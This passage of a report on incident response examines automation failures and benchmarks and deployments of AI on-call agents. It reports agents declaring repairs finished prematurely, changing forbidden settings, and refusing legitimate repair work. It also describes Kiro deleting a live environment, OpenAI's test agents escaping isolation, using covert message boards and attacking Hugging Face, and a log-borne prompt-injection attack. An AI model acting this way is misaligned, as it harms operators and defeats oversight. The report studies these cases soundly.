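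The companies' own rules for publishing incident reports produce this bias. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers. InfoQ reports that an earlier VOID study found hardly any "near misses", which are incidents that needed a response but had no noticeable effect outside the company. The search terms add some bias too, because one of them, "retry storm", already describes automation doing harm. Nash's study is good evidence that automation can hinder a repair, since a few clear cases are enough to establish that, but the 75% figure covers only incidents that were bad enough to publish.

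### Mean time to resolution

Companies often judge their operations by mean time to resolution, the average time from the start of an incident to its end. In an earlier talk, *Tales from the VOID*, Nash (2022) used nearly 2,000 reports from 660 organizations to argue that this average is unreliable.

How long the AWS outage lasted depends on which services are counted. DynamoDB was unavailable for about two and a half hours, and the main disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours. AWS did not finish restoring some customers' Redshift databases until 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

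Long incidents also dominate the average. If a company has nine outages of 20 minutes in a year and one that lasts as long as AWS's, its mean outage length is 105 minutes. If it has ten outages of 20 minutes the next year, the mean falls by 81%, even if its engineers have learned nothing.

Automation distorts the figure further. If a company has 90 easy incidents of ten minutes each and ten hard ones of three hours each, the mean is 27 minutes. If a new program then prevents all the easy ones, total downtime falls by a third, but the mean rises to 180 minutes. If the company instead records the 90 as incidents that the program resolved in one minute each, the mean drops to 19 minutes, even though the hard ones take as long as before. Forrester's *Beware The Automation Paradox* quotes an executive at a software vendor who had seen the figure rise as customers became more sophisticated. This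 is only one person's impression, but it is consistent with the example above.

Nash recommends tracking service-level objectives and the effort needed to coordinate a response, and studying near misses. Coordination effort is harder to record than start and end times, which may be why most companies report the times. A claim that an AI product has halved the mean time to resolution should at least include the number of incidents, their total duration and the results for the hard ones.

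### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, was mainly about industrial plants, but it anticipated much of what AWS's engineers went through that night. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them from the system, but still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. At AWS these tasks included restoring a record after all three Enactors had become stuck, and recovering EC2 without a procedure for doing so.

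Operators who take over from a machine also have to act before they have had time to build up a detailed sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get this sense before they took control. AWS's engineers needed 50 minutes to find out that DNS was the problem. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely step in.

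Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. At AWS, the slow Enactor kept retrying. An alert when a plan took far longer than usual might have given engineers time to stop it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to monitor what they control for unusual changes. She also asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working, and the same question applies to health checks that fail on healthy equipment.

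Bainbridge's paper is a few pages long and argues from other people's studies. Engineers who run web services differ from her plant operators because many of them write the automation they supervise. In *A Mature Role for Automation*, on Kitchen Soap, Allspaw says that automation already covers basically everything in web operations, from releasing software to collecting measurements. An engineer who wrote one of those programs knows a good deal about how it can fail, but her employer loses that knowledge when she leaves. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that The Register blamed AWS's slow recovery on the departure of people who knew the systems well. That explanation is plausible, but AWS's timings can't confirm it.

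### The substitution myth

The substitution myth is the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues trace it to early attempts to divide work by listing what people and machines each do better. They argue that automating one task changes how all the others depend on each other. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) object to such lists because automation changes how people work and which skills they need. They would rather ask how people and machines can work together.

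On a list of this kind, updating DNS records belongs to the machine, since it would be impractical for AWS to maintain hundreds of thousands of them by hand. But the automation created new work, because somebody had to know how three Enactors could interfere with one another and how to repair the store of plans if they did. The health checks also replaced human judgment about whether a machine was broken, and the program removed machines from service when they failed. An engineer who saw many machines fail, recover and fail again might have suspected the checks, particularly if she knew about the backlog in network settings.

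Bradshaw and colleagues also use Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for machines that do a lot without showing people what they are doing or will do next. The resource program behind Google's 2021 outage fits the description because it cut a critical service's allowance without warning anyone.

### Why Google adopted STAMP

Falzone and Treynor Sloss use that outage as a worked example to explain why Google added Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), to its practice. Google's analysis method for finding dangerous actions is based on STAMP, which treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators using STAMP ask which interactions lacked adequate control, whereas an ordinary postmortem looks for the part that broke.

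Falzone and Treynor Sloss think Google's postmortems usually describe an outage as a chain of events, which leads engineers to fix one link. The choice of first link is arbitrary, since the outage could be said to begin when the servers stopped, when someone introduced the bug, or when someone first automated the task. Engineers also use postmortems to predict future failures from past ones, but SREs work hard to prevent the failures that would supply the evidence. Service-level objectives are also limited because they usually measure one component at a time. Most of these methods test whether a system behaves as its designers intended, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss also want to know whether the design was right.

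They list four things that anything controlling a process needs: a goal, a way to act, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. Enactor A had a goal and could act. Its model was a single check, which was out of date by the time it wrote its changes, and it overwrote the plan in force without first looking at it.

An action can be unsafe in four ways:

- Nobody takes it when it is needed.
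- It is the wrong action, or an inadequate one.
- It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Google's resource program wrongly cut the service's allowance below its current use. Engineers turn this into a requirement that the program never cut an allowance below current use, then look for ways the program could violate it. The program might contain an error or receive false information or none, its command might never arrive, or the system that receives the command might handle it incorrectly.

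The most worrying possibility was that the resource program would receive false information. Its figure for current usage came from several data collectors and complicated arithmetic. Google's engineers had put a lot of effort into the method for adjusting allowances and much less into the usage figure it relied on. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that the feedback a controller receives is often less well understood than the commands it gives. Several of the repairs were in parts of Google's systems that had seemed unrelated.

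In this method, a "hazard state" is a condition in which a loss will follow if circumstances turn bad enough. Google's service was in one for weeks, which was long enough to act if anyone had been looking. The example illustrates the method well, but it is weaker evidence that the method predicts outages, because Google chose an outage that had already happened.

The same questions apply to the AWS case. Deleting a plan is obviously unsafe while an endpoint is still using it, so the cleanup should never delete an active plan. An engineer could have written that requirement without foreseeing a slow Enactor, which is the method's main advantage over fault injection. The analysis looks easier in hindsight than it is, however, because a real one has to ask when each action in the system would be unsafe.

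Leveson had already presented her ideas to SREs at a conference in 2019. *Constraints and Controls* (Nolan, 2020) describes two incidents in which no part of the system was broken. In the first, which is one of Leveson's examples, a fighter pilot on an exercise selected a dummy missile. An antenna was blocking its tube, and the aircraft's software was designed to choose another missile in such cases, so the aircraft fired a live one. The second was an outage at Reddit in August 2016. Engineers had turned off the program that adjusts the number of servers because they were working on its source of data. Another program, which enforces standard settings, turned it back on, and the site went down.

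Nolan is less inclined than Falzone and Treynor Sloss to see STAMP as a departure from SRE. She thinks it describes what SREs already do. In her reading, an objective specifies how a system should behave, an indicator provides feedback, and error budgets and weekly production meetings are controls. Both views can be right, since a team may have all these controls without applying any of them to the program that deletes old plans.

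### Where failure moved

After two decades of SRE, software reliably releases new versions, configures and replaces servers, collects measurements, and moves traffic away from a failing data center. These tasks come up often, so engineers find and correct the mistakes in the programs that do them. It is also usually easy to tell whether a task succeeded, and if it failed, there is a spare server or an earlier version to use instead.

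Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that failures at Google have become rarer even as its services have grown, though they give no figures. Nobody has counted the outages that automation prevented across the industry. The large outages that companies describe often arise from interactions between programs that each work as designed, or from a program acting on a false reading. A system that normally runs well may also be unable to restart after a long interruption, and a single wrong action can affect a whole region before anyone notices.

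People still do most of the work in these cases. On Google's podcast *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash said that companies will need more experts as they use more AI. Her data do not establish this, since they come from published incidents and mostly concern ordinary automation. They do support her objection to the postmortem heading "where we got lucky". She argues that luck is often somebody's expertise, and she would prefer a heading for what people did well.

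AWS plans to keep these operations automated but limit what the software can do. EC2 will slow incoming work as its queue grows, and new tests will cover lease recovery. AWS will also cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Someone still has to choose that cap, and broken machines will stay in service if it is too low. If it is too high, another round of false alarms could remove more capacity than customers can spare.

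## AI agents on call

The engineers who ended AWS's outage had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault and improvise repairs. Companies now want AI agents to do this work, or at least start it before an engineer wakes up. Researchers have built several tests of how well agents do it, and a few companies have described the agents they already use.

### One incident at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a small working system, such as an online shop or a hotel booking site, and breaks it in one of 90 ways. The agent can read logs and measurements and run commands. It submits a written diagnosis, then tries to repair the system. A program checks whether the service has recovered, and a language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about the cause, its details and the extent of the damage. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100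 sampled diagnoses.

The coding agent Claude Code had the highest diagnosis rate (72.6%), and Stratus, an agent designed for operations, had the highest repair rate (78.5%). No single agent achieved both, so quoting the two figures together makes agents look better than they are. Claude Code also had the highest rate of diagnosing and repairing a fault in the same run, at 60.7%. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

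Agents often repaired faults they had misunderstood. Claude Code succeeded in 84% of runs when its diagnosis was right and in 54% when it was wrong. Some agents matched a symptom to a familiar remedy, and others kept trying things until the failure went away.

Clark and colleagues also ran the tests with harmless disturbances in the background, such as a program that crashed and restarted by itself. Every agent's diagnosis rate fell, and Claude Code's dropped to 62.6%. The agents pursued the first plausible anomaly they found, and in several cases they dismissed evidence of the real fault because it was unrelated to that anomaly. Stratus's repair rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, a bigger drop than in its diagnosis rate, although Clark and colleagues describe repairs as more robust to these disturbances than diagnoses.

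Thirteen of the 90 problems were of kinds absent from earlier tests. Some involved failing hardware, and others involved an overload that continued after its trigger had gone, like the one in AWS's lease program. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 28.2% of these, compared with 60.8% of the problems taken from older tests. When a disk returned errors, Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's code and never examined the disk. In the overload problems, no agent identified both interacting causes.

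Chance probably has a large effect on the figures for the new problems. Thirteen problems with three attempts each make only 39 runs. Claude Code got 11 right without the background disturbances and 19 right with them, although the disturbances are unlikely to have helped.

### Sixty faults in an hour

In SREGym, the agent is told that something is broken and that it should fix it. An on-call engineer has to work that out from alerts, sometimes for several incidents at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore injected about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, with an average of about six active at a time. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of the alerts could have come from more than one active fault. Some faults arrived as ordinary changes to code or settings that had passed basic checks, so rolling back a release could be the right repair.

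The agent wakes every two minutes, works for up to 110 seconds and keeps notes for its next turn. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes before the test removes it, which leaves the agent roughly two to six turns. To get full credit, it has to group the fault's alerts into an incident, name the service and the exact component or change responsible, and repair the fault in time. If a, b and c are 1 for success and 0 for failure at these three steps, then:

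- Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) ÷ 3

The value of d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden action, such as reading a protected password, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula multiplies the steps, a correct diagnosis earns nothing unless the agent has also grouped the alerts. In Tian and colleagues' worked example, the agent handles one of four faults completely, only groups the alerts for another, and misses the other two. The average is (1 + 1/3) ÷ 4, so the score is 33.3. Attempting a forbidden action would halve it.

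These are some of the results with the model Kimi K2.5. The runbook uses no model.

| Method | How it works | Alerts grouped | Cause located | Repaired in time | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep-agent | Fixed rules group alerts; one model call per turn does the rest | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | A fixed table gives one action for each alert | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
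| ORBIT | An agent with memory of its open incidents | 76.8% | 0% | 0% | 25.6 |
| ReAct | A model alternates between reasoning and using tools | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| RAG | One model call per turn, without grouping rules | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 23.5 |
| Claude Code | A coding agent | 37.9% | 5.0% | 0% | 13.4 |

The two best methods, Keep-agent and the runbook, rely on fixed rules. Keep-agent uses the same prompt and model as RAG, but groups the alerts by rules instead of leaving that to the model. This added almost 18 points, and 23 points with GPT-5.6 Luna, the other model that Tian and colleagues tried. ORBIT also groups its alerts with ordinary code before it consults the model, and its whole score came from that step. The runbook restarts a program that has crashed and undoes the last release when errors rise. It beat every method that used a language model except Keep-agent,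 and it beat Keep-agent too when Keep-agent ran on Luna.

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. Only Keep-agent completed all three steps for any fault, and it did so three times. The agents usually acted on the right service but chose the wrong remedy. In one run, Claude Code identified a service with a bad release. It tried two settings changes that had no effect, then a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. It finally rolled back the release with two minutes left, but the rollback did not take effect in time.

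Tian and colleagues say they designed this harsh test to stress agents rather than imitate a normal hour. They included no human team for comparison. AWS's engineers needed 50 minutes to trace their outage to DNS, so people might also repair very few faults that disappear within twelve minutes. The researchers chose both models for their low cost and budgeted less than $8 for each run. When they injected only five faults and left them in place until the end, ReAct repaired half of them, though those runs also differed from the main ones in other ways.

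The ranking could also change with a different schedule of faults. On one application, ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on three schedules. It scored 7.3 even though it made the most repairs in that run, because a repair earns nothing if the agent failed to group the alerts or locate the cause.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much users suffered, relative to a run in which nobody intervened. Users suffered 11% more with the runbook, but 7% less with ORBIT, even though ORBIT never changed anything in the system. A difference of that size can evidently arise by chance, so the runbook may not have done any harm.

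### Frontier models that stop too soon or do too much

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 20 repair tasks, in 3,000 attempts overall. The agent has an hour and limited permissions to repair the system while simulated customers keep using it. When the agent finishes, a program measures errors and delays for three minutes. The program also restarts the service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. The agent also fails if it changed settings outside the task's limits or damaged protected data.

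GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 64.3% (given as 65% in the paper's conclusion). Averaged over all its reasoning settings, Astra passed 59% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. With only 20 tasks, Fu and colleagues cannot say with confidence which is better. The weakest models passed about a quarter of the time. These scores cannot be compared directly with SRE-Marathon's, which come from weaker models and a much tighter schedule, but they suggest that current models can complete many repairs when they have time.

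Agents often found the right repair but still failed. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of attempts they eventually took every action in the reference solution. Yet 41% of those attempts failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still draining or before duplicate records left by the fault had been cleaned up. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by undoing its own repair. For example, it would restore a limit on database connections and later raise it past the permitted maximum.

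Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 19% of the time. Fu and colleagues recommend checking the service under load and otherwise leaving the repair alone. The advice is sensible, but the figures overstate the effect of delay, because an agent that sees the service still failing has a good reason to keep working.

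More reasoning made little difference either. Across eight models, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, a gain that could be due to chance, while the cost per attempt more than doubled. Models also sometimes refused a task because their safeguards misclassified it as hacking. Retrying usually worked, but a company that relies on an agent overnight should find out beforehand how often the agent refuses.

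Fu and colleagues cite other tests that suggest repair is the weak step. In one, between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair. DBA-Bench, which uses live databases, is one of the few direct comparisons with people. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, and the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%.

In ORCA-bench, agents diagnose faults from recorded data but don't repair them. Of its 1,079 cases, 195 contain no fault. These cases matter because many real alerts are false alarms, and an agent that always reports a fault will send engineers looking for problems that don't exist. According to Fu and colleagues, the weakest model invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports.

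### Agents at Anthropic, Amazon and Krafton

Most companies that have described their on-call agents also sell them. Anthropic says its on-call agent, the one that keeps lessons.md, has a median time of 14 minutes from the opening of an incident to its first posted analysis. Its quickest diagnoses of a root cause took no more than four minutes. One evening an engineer heard that about 44 tests had stopped running. The agent traced this to a setting that someone had switched on that morning and said it was safe to switch off. A colleague switched it off, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that errors were back to normal.

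Anthropic doesn't report how often the first analysis is right, or how long engineers used to take to produce one. The agent also reads every relevant alert and decides whether to page an engineer or let the problem wait until morning. If it wrongly decides to wait, the problem may go unnoticed for hours, and the median response time may not reflect the mistake.

At Amazon, an agent investigates alarms for the service behind the coding assistant Kiro. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses to customers were stopping partway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis with its evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and typed one sentence saying what should happen next. A week earlier, another alarm had looked like a general shortage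 of capacity. The agent matched each error to the servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% came from two isolated groups of servers.

The agent has 107 written playbooks and reads only the one that fits the alarm. For ambiguous questions, it consults models from three companies and collects more evidence if they disagree. This is a reasonable precaution against common-mode failure. Engineers' corrections go into every later session, but the program that collects them once failed by accepting whatever text was pending.

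Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. Triage is therefore mostly a search for evidence, but the percentage is a poor measure of risk. In an investigation of 300 calls, about nine would change something, and one of those could delete a database. The Kiro team gets stronger protection by giving the agent read-only access to AWS accounts.

Krafton, which makes the video game PUBG: Battlegrounds, reports the largest improvement and gives AI the least credit. According to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, the company's mean time to repair fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, and its mean time to detect an incident fell from 8.8 minutes to 1.6. It had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in roughly the first five months of 2026. Junghun Kim, an engineer at Krafton, attributes the improvement to nine years of work on incident response, including clear records of who owns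 which code. He was speaking at a conference run by Datadog, which sells AI agents for incident response, so he had little reason to play down their contribution.

Krafton's engineers use AI to search for causes and draft postmortems, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the other changes. The averages also have the weaknesses that Nash described. Even so, Krafton's figures are a reason to be cautious about vendors' claims, because a company that bought an agent halfway through such an improvement could easily credit the agent for it.

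### Claude's mistakes in Anthropic's own incidents

Alex Palcuie, who works at Anthropic on keeping Claude available to customers, gave a talk called *Can Claude Fix Itself?* at the QCon London conference in 2026. His account is more skeptical than Anthropic's marketing. When people ask him whether Claude now fixes its own incidents, he says no and points out that his team is still hiring.

Palcuie considers Claude far better than people at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked Claude to investigate rising errors on one of Anthropic's models. Claude found a bug in the image-processing code, then noticed that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images. It checked when those accounts were created and found about 4,000 similar ones, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug to another team and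 not called the staff who handle account abuse.

Claude is much less reliable at working out causes. To answer quickly, Anthropic's servers store the results of calculations they have already done on a conversation. If they lose this store, they have to redo a lot of work at once, and on a graph, requests roughly double just as errors appear. Each time, Claude said that customers were sending more requests and that Anthropic needed more servers, when engineers should have been repairing the store. Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times, but he thinks a new engineer would believe it. He could add the explanation to Claude's instructions, but he expects Claude to make the same kind of mistake in other situations.

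He also has Claude draft postmortems from chat messages and meeting transcripts. The drafts read well, but they give a single cause and leave out history that only people know, such as why nobody had tested a backup database. Engineers who trusted these documents could spread false accounts of past incidents through the company. His team now tells Claude to mark anything uncertain, and does not treat a postmortem as official until someone has resolved every mark. This misses any error that Claude does not mark. Summaries for the next shift have caused him less trouble, because the agent only has to condense what engineers have already written.

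Palcuie's examples are anecdotes about models older than those in Incident-Arena, and newer models may confuse correlation with cause less often. But the agents in SREGym made a similar error when they pursued the first anomaly they saw. Both cases suggest that engineers should ask an agent what evidence would disprove its explanation before they act on it.

### Read-only access and authority to act

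Beth Adele Long, who works with Allspaw at Adaptive Capacity Labs, wants agents to have only read access during incidents. In a discussion published in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), she argues that any permission powerful enough to be useful is probably dangerous, and that responders who are already confused would have to undo strange decisions an agent had made very quickly. She adds that people know from experience how far to trust a colleague, but don't have time during an incident to check an agent's long explanation.

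In the same discussion, Allspaw doubts that people can judge how much time AI saves them. He cites a 2025 study by the research organization METR in which software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The study is weak evidence about current agents, but it is a good reason to measure time savings instead of asking engineers to estimate them. Allspaw also wants to know which events an AI leaves out when it builds a timeline.

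Some vendors want agents to respond first. NeuBird puts its agent in the incident commander's role, and Devin Oncall, a product that Clark and colleagues list, answers pages and calls a person when it needs one. The best argument for this is speed. Palcuie says it can take five or ten minutes to get to a computer after a page. Facebook's engineers drained a failing data center before they knew the cause, and an agent with permission to do the same could start before an engineer was out of bed.

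At several companies, an agent prepares a repair and a person approves it. LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act* describes an agent that posts a proposed correction to a customer's record in a chat, with buttons to approve or reject it. At LaunchDarkly, a second agent reviews the first agent's plan before an engineer sees the resulting code change. AWS has published a similar design in which a plan from its DevOps Agent becomes a code change that a person reviews.

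Approval helps only if the person can recognize a bad repair. Budichenko asserts, without giving evidence, in slides for the SREcon26 conference that people rubber-stamp an agent's suggestions. Suppose the food delivery company's agent proposes at 3 a.m. to restart the order queue, and Priya has approved its last 50 proposals without finding a problem. She will probably approve this one too, and the restart will erase several hundred orders. She would be more likely to stop it if the request showed how many orders were in the queue and whether anyone could recover them afterwards.

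Companies therefore have to decide about each kind of action separately. An agent could reasonably roll back a release from the last hour on its own if the old version is known to work and a program checks the result. Deleting data or shutting down a region should need a person. Anthropic already divides authority this way. The setup it offers to other teams is read-only, and most of its own agent's repairs are code changes that an engineer reviews. But the engineer who built that agent also runs another agent, which uses his permissions to gradually turn new features on or off.

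The system should enforce an agent's limits, wherever they are set, because instructions alone do not. In 448 of the 1,948 failures in Incident-Arena, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change, often in a different part of the system from the fault. Fu and colleagues detected these changes afterwards, but a company would want to block them.

Read access has risks of its own. Budichenko describes an attack in which someone gets an application to log a malicious instruction, such as one to reveal passwords or customers' data. An agent investigating an incident then reads the log and follows the instruction. Even an agent that cannot change the system could leak this data if it can send messages outside the company, so engineers have to restrict where it can send information as well as what it can alter.

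CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) recommends keeping a permanent record of every action an agent takes. The record would include what the agent saw, the rules and model version in use, the explanations it rejected and the outcome. Automatic logs can supply most of this, but the rejected explanations have to come from the agent, whose account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

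### Losing practice

Palcuie worries most about how engineers will learn. If Claude finds the fault and suggests a rollback, and he approves it and it works, he isn't sure what he has learned. In his view, experienced responders are good because they have been through many incidents and watched others debug them. Junior engineers would no longer get easy incidents to learn from, and might misjudge how to respond when the agent fails at a hard one. Bainbridge had made a similar argument about operators in automated plants.

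If a team of eight shares 100 incidents a year, each engineer responds to 12 or 13. If an agent takes over the 90 easiest, each engineer is left with about one hard incident a year.

Palcuie also fears that teams will lose their incentive to fix recurring faults. Small teams traditionally carry the pager for their own service, so they want to fix whatever keeps waking them. If an agent restarts the same faulty program every night, nobody is woken and the team loses that reason to repair it. A monthly list of faults the agent has handled more than once would at least make them visible, and the team could set aside time to fix them.

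There is little evidence that working with agents erodes engineers' skills. Eric Swanson, an engineer at MagicSchool AI, told TechTarget that he fears agents will dull engineers' thinking, and Budichenko's slides list juniors who never learn manual skills and seniors whose skills fade. Neither offers measurements. Engineers' own impressions wouldn't settle the question, since the developers in METR's study misjudged even their own speed.

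A colleague who had been on Palcuie's team for two or three months, with no on-call training, gave Claude some logs, and Claude found the crashing line of code before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of them. But Palcuie expects a newcomer to accept Claude's wrong explanation when the servers lose their stored calculations. He can tell it is wrong because he has seen that outage many times.

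There is also a good argument for letting agents take over routine repairs. Palcuie himself hopes this will free engineers to prevent whole classes of incidents. That work also requires understanding the system, and it may teach engineers more than a tenth identical rollback would. Swanson concedes that some manual skills will become useless. The danger is losing the skills people still need when the agent is wrong or unavailable.

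A company could measure this with drills like Tom's, run without the agents. It could give the same faults to teams that have worked with an agent for a year and to teams that have not, and compare how long they take and how often they choose the right repair. It could also have engineers handle every fifth easy incident themselves, with the agent's analysis hidden until they have written down their own. For the team of eight, that would be 18 incidents a year, which would raise each engineer's share from about one to between three and four. Some of those incidents would last longer, so the company should choose ones that do little harm to customers.

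## Two incidents caused by AI agents: Amazon and OpenAI

An AI agent with permission to repair a system can also damage it. Amazon and OpenAI build, use and sell AI agents, and each has had to review what its own agents did. Amazon did so after an outage of one minor service in December 2025, and OpenAI did so after its agents attacked another company in July 2026.

### Two accounts of an outage at Amazon

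In mid-December, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a customer-facing service for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that an AI tool had been central to another outage in recent months. Three of them identified it as Amazon Q Developer, an older chatbot that helps engineers write code. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

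Amazon published a reply a day later. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed user error, a role with the wrong access settings, and said no customer had asked about the interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* adds that the region was one of two in mainland China.

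The accounts overlap more than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon told the Financial Times it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", so it accepts that they were. Its reply omits the duration and the deletion. A spokesperson quoted in The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* called the event "brief", which is an understatement if it lasted 13 hours. With a 99.9% objective, a complete outage of that length would use up 18 months of error budget, although few customers need their cost reports urgently.

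The facts of the second outage are harder to establish. Amazon first told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It then published a reply calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event affected only a system outside AWS, but then Amazon has not denied that an AI tool was involved in a second outage.

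### What a blameless review would ask

Amazon says its postmortem process, Correction of Error, covers incidents whether or not they affect customers, and the company wrote an internal postmortem of this one. Outsiders have seen only its conclusion, "user error." The full document may go much further, but Etsy's facilitators would treat that conclusion as the start of a blameless review, as they did when Phil said he hadn't been paying attention.

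Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but not in these two cases. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A facilitator would ask who had expected narrower permissions and whether the engineer could have noticed the difference. They would also ask what Kiro displayed before it deleted the environment and whether the engineer had approved similar plans before without trouble.

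The review should look closely at the missing approval, because an engineer who reads and accepts an agent's plan may feel that two parties have checked the change, while the access system treats them as one. The review might also look at management. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their use closely. Rasmussen described this kind of pressure for efficiency, though nothing published shows that it influenced this engineer.

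"AI error" would be no better as a finding, because it would only move the blame from the user to the agent. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but a person might not have chosen to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no error rates with or without them. Its engineers could give Kiro the same task 20 times on a test copy. If it chose deletion in ten of those runs, correcting one role would not be enough, because the agent would probably do the same wherever it had permission.

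### Peer review compared with a release freeze

After the outage, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems and gave staff more training. Unlike a release freeze, which lasts only from when a service exhausts its error budget until it recovers, peer review applies at all times. It can therefore prevent a harmful change to a service that has not failed yet.

Peer review takes longer as the number of changes grows. If an engineer makes five changes a day and a colleague spends ten minutes reviewing each, the reviews take 50 minutes. If an agent helps the engineer make 20, they take more than three hours, and the colleague will probably start to skim. An agent that produces more changes therefore weakens the check on its own work, unless the company limits how many it may submit.

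Amazon's phrase "peer review for production access" also doesn't specify whether the colleague approves each action or only the access. If the colleague approves only the access, they could grant it for a sensible-sounding repair and never see the deletion 20 minutes later. The agent that investigates alarms for Kiro's own service avoids this problem because it has read-only access to AWS accounts. An agent that has to make changes could still be required to get separate approval for each deletion.

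### Missed warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had opportunities to act in the weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates:

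| Date | What people noticed or did |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and finds forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders investigating an outage find that agents have taken control of an internal software store |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume after a rebuild |
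| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and stop its tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

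The responders on June 27 knew that agents were using the software store as a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or see why it mattered. Their team blocked the route the agents had used and removed a shared password, and the rebuild happened to erase the messages. These repairs were reasonable for a security flaw but did not address why agents kept looking for a way out, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

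OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. They may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since a hacking test is supposed to produce alarming activity. If so, this was normalization of deviance, as at NASA before the Challenger accident.

OpenAI's technical report ends with a table of key technical events, some only minutes apart. Nearly all are actions by agents, and the table omits the observation in May and the decision on June 27. The report names no employees, which protects them from blame. But a blameless review also has to reconstruct what the on-call staff saw and why continuing made sense to them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the early signs.

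### Detection and containment

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, the victim of the attack, detected and investigated it. Language models sorted its security alerts, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. Its staff then used agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that they could run on their own machines. The disclosure advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one.

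Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes, any day of the week. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend, so slow paging may have helped them.

OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. Nine days after the agents first broke in, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

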